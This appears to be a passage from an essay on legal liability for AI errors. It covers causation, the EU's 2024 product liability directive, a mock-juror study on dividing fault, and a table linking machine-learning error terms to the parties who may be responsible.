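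Proof of a better design may still not help a particular victim. Selbst asks how anyone could tell whether a defect caused an injury or a sound system would have made the same error. Suppose a system gets 10,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, and a reasonable alternative would have got 6,000 wrong. If those 6,000 are all among the 10,000, the bad design harmed 4,000 people. Each victim then has a 40% chance of being one of those 4,000, and American courts normally require more than 50%, so all 10,000 could lose. But if the alternative's 6,000 errors would all have fallen on other people, it would have spared all 10,000 victims. Running several trained copies of the alternative on the victims' cases would show which situation is closer to the truth.

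### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. A claimant still has to show a defect, which depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, so an error at the noise floor doesn't automatically make a product defective.

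A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect when the product was released or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The test is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own staff not having read the research. A developer whose image classifier fails on new cameras would struggle to use the defence, because D'Amour and colleagues described that danger in 2020. Developers who keep control of a product through updates also have to keep up with later discoveries. Member states can exclude the defence for some kinds of product, so the result may vary between countries.

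### How jurors divide the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each participant read two of four invented cases, one of which was about an AI system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI system itself. In at least one case, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

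One participant had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, when the deployer's AI system could no longer be blamed, the participant gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, so the deployer's share fell. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Many of these participants had scaled up everyone's share roughly in proportion. In 27% of the responses, the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would have given them.

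These figures are less alarming than they look. The 73% leakage figure includes any fault that didn't go to the deployer, and it is debatable whether the deployer should bear all of it. No comparison group divided the fault twice without the announcement, so some participants may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to it. Participants also answered alone and online, whereas jurors deliberate together.

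Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the party with more duty and ability received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when participants gave the same answers for two parties, the parties' shares of fault were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Duty and ability therefore predicted the order of fault much better than its amount. An assessor should be similarly wary of turning error terms into percentages of blame.

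The experiment also tested legal rules with thresholds, where a small change in someone's share of fault can greatly change who pays. After learning about a threshold, participants moved a share across it in only 10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant who did so raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly the required 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case.

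### A verdict for each term

The parties in this table are only candidates, and one person may fill several roles. The last row covers choices that none of the four terms measures.

| Term | Who may be at fault | Possible excuse | What defeats the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | Whoever chose the inputs, checked the labels or put the system to use | No predictor could do better with these inputs | A better input or cleaner labels were affordable, or the noise made the use unreasonable |
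| Approximation error | The designer | The narrow class suited the data, the computing limit or the need to check the model | A feasible alternative had lower total error, and the designer could have foreseen the omission |
| Estimation error | The data collector, or whoever set the labelling budget | More data didn't exist, or would have cost more than the harm it prevented | The learning curve showed that more labels were worth buying, or the system could have declined to answer |
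| Optimization error | The training engineer, or whoever limited the computing time | The search was intractable, or stopping early lowered the true risk | A restart, a longer run or a standard method would have found a better model at a reasonable cost |
| Wrong loss or population | Whoever defined the task or approved the use | Nobody could have discovered the mismatch at the time | An affordable check would have revealed it before anyone came to harm |
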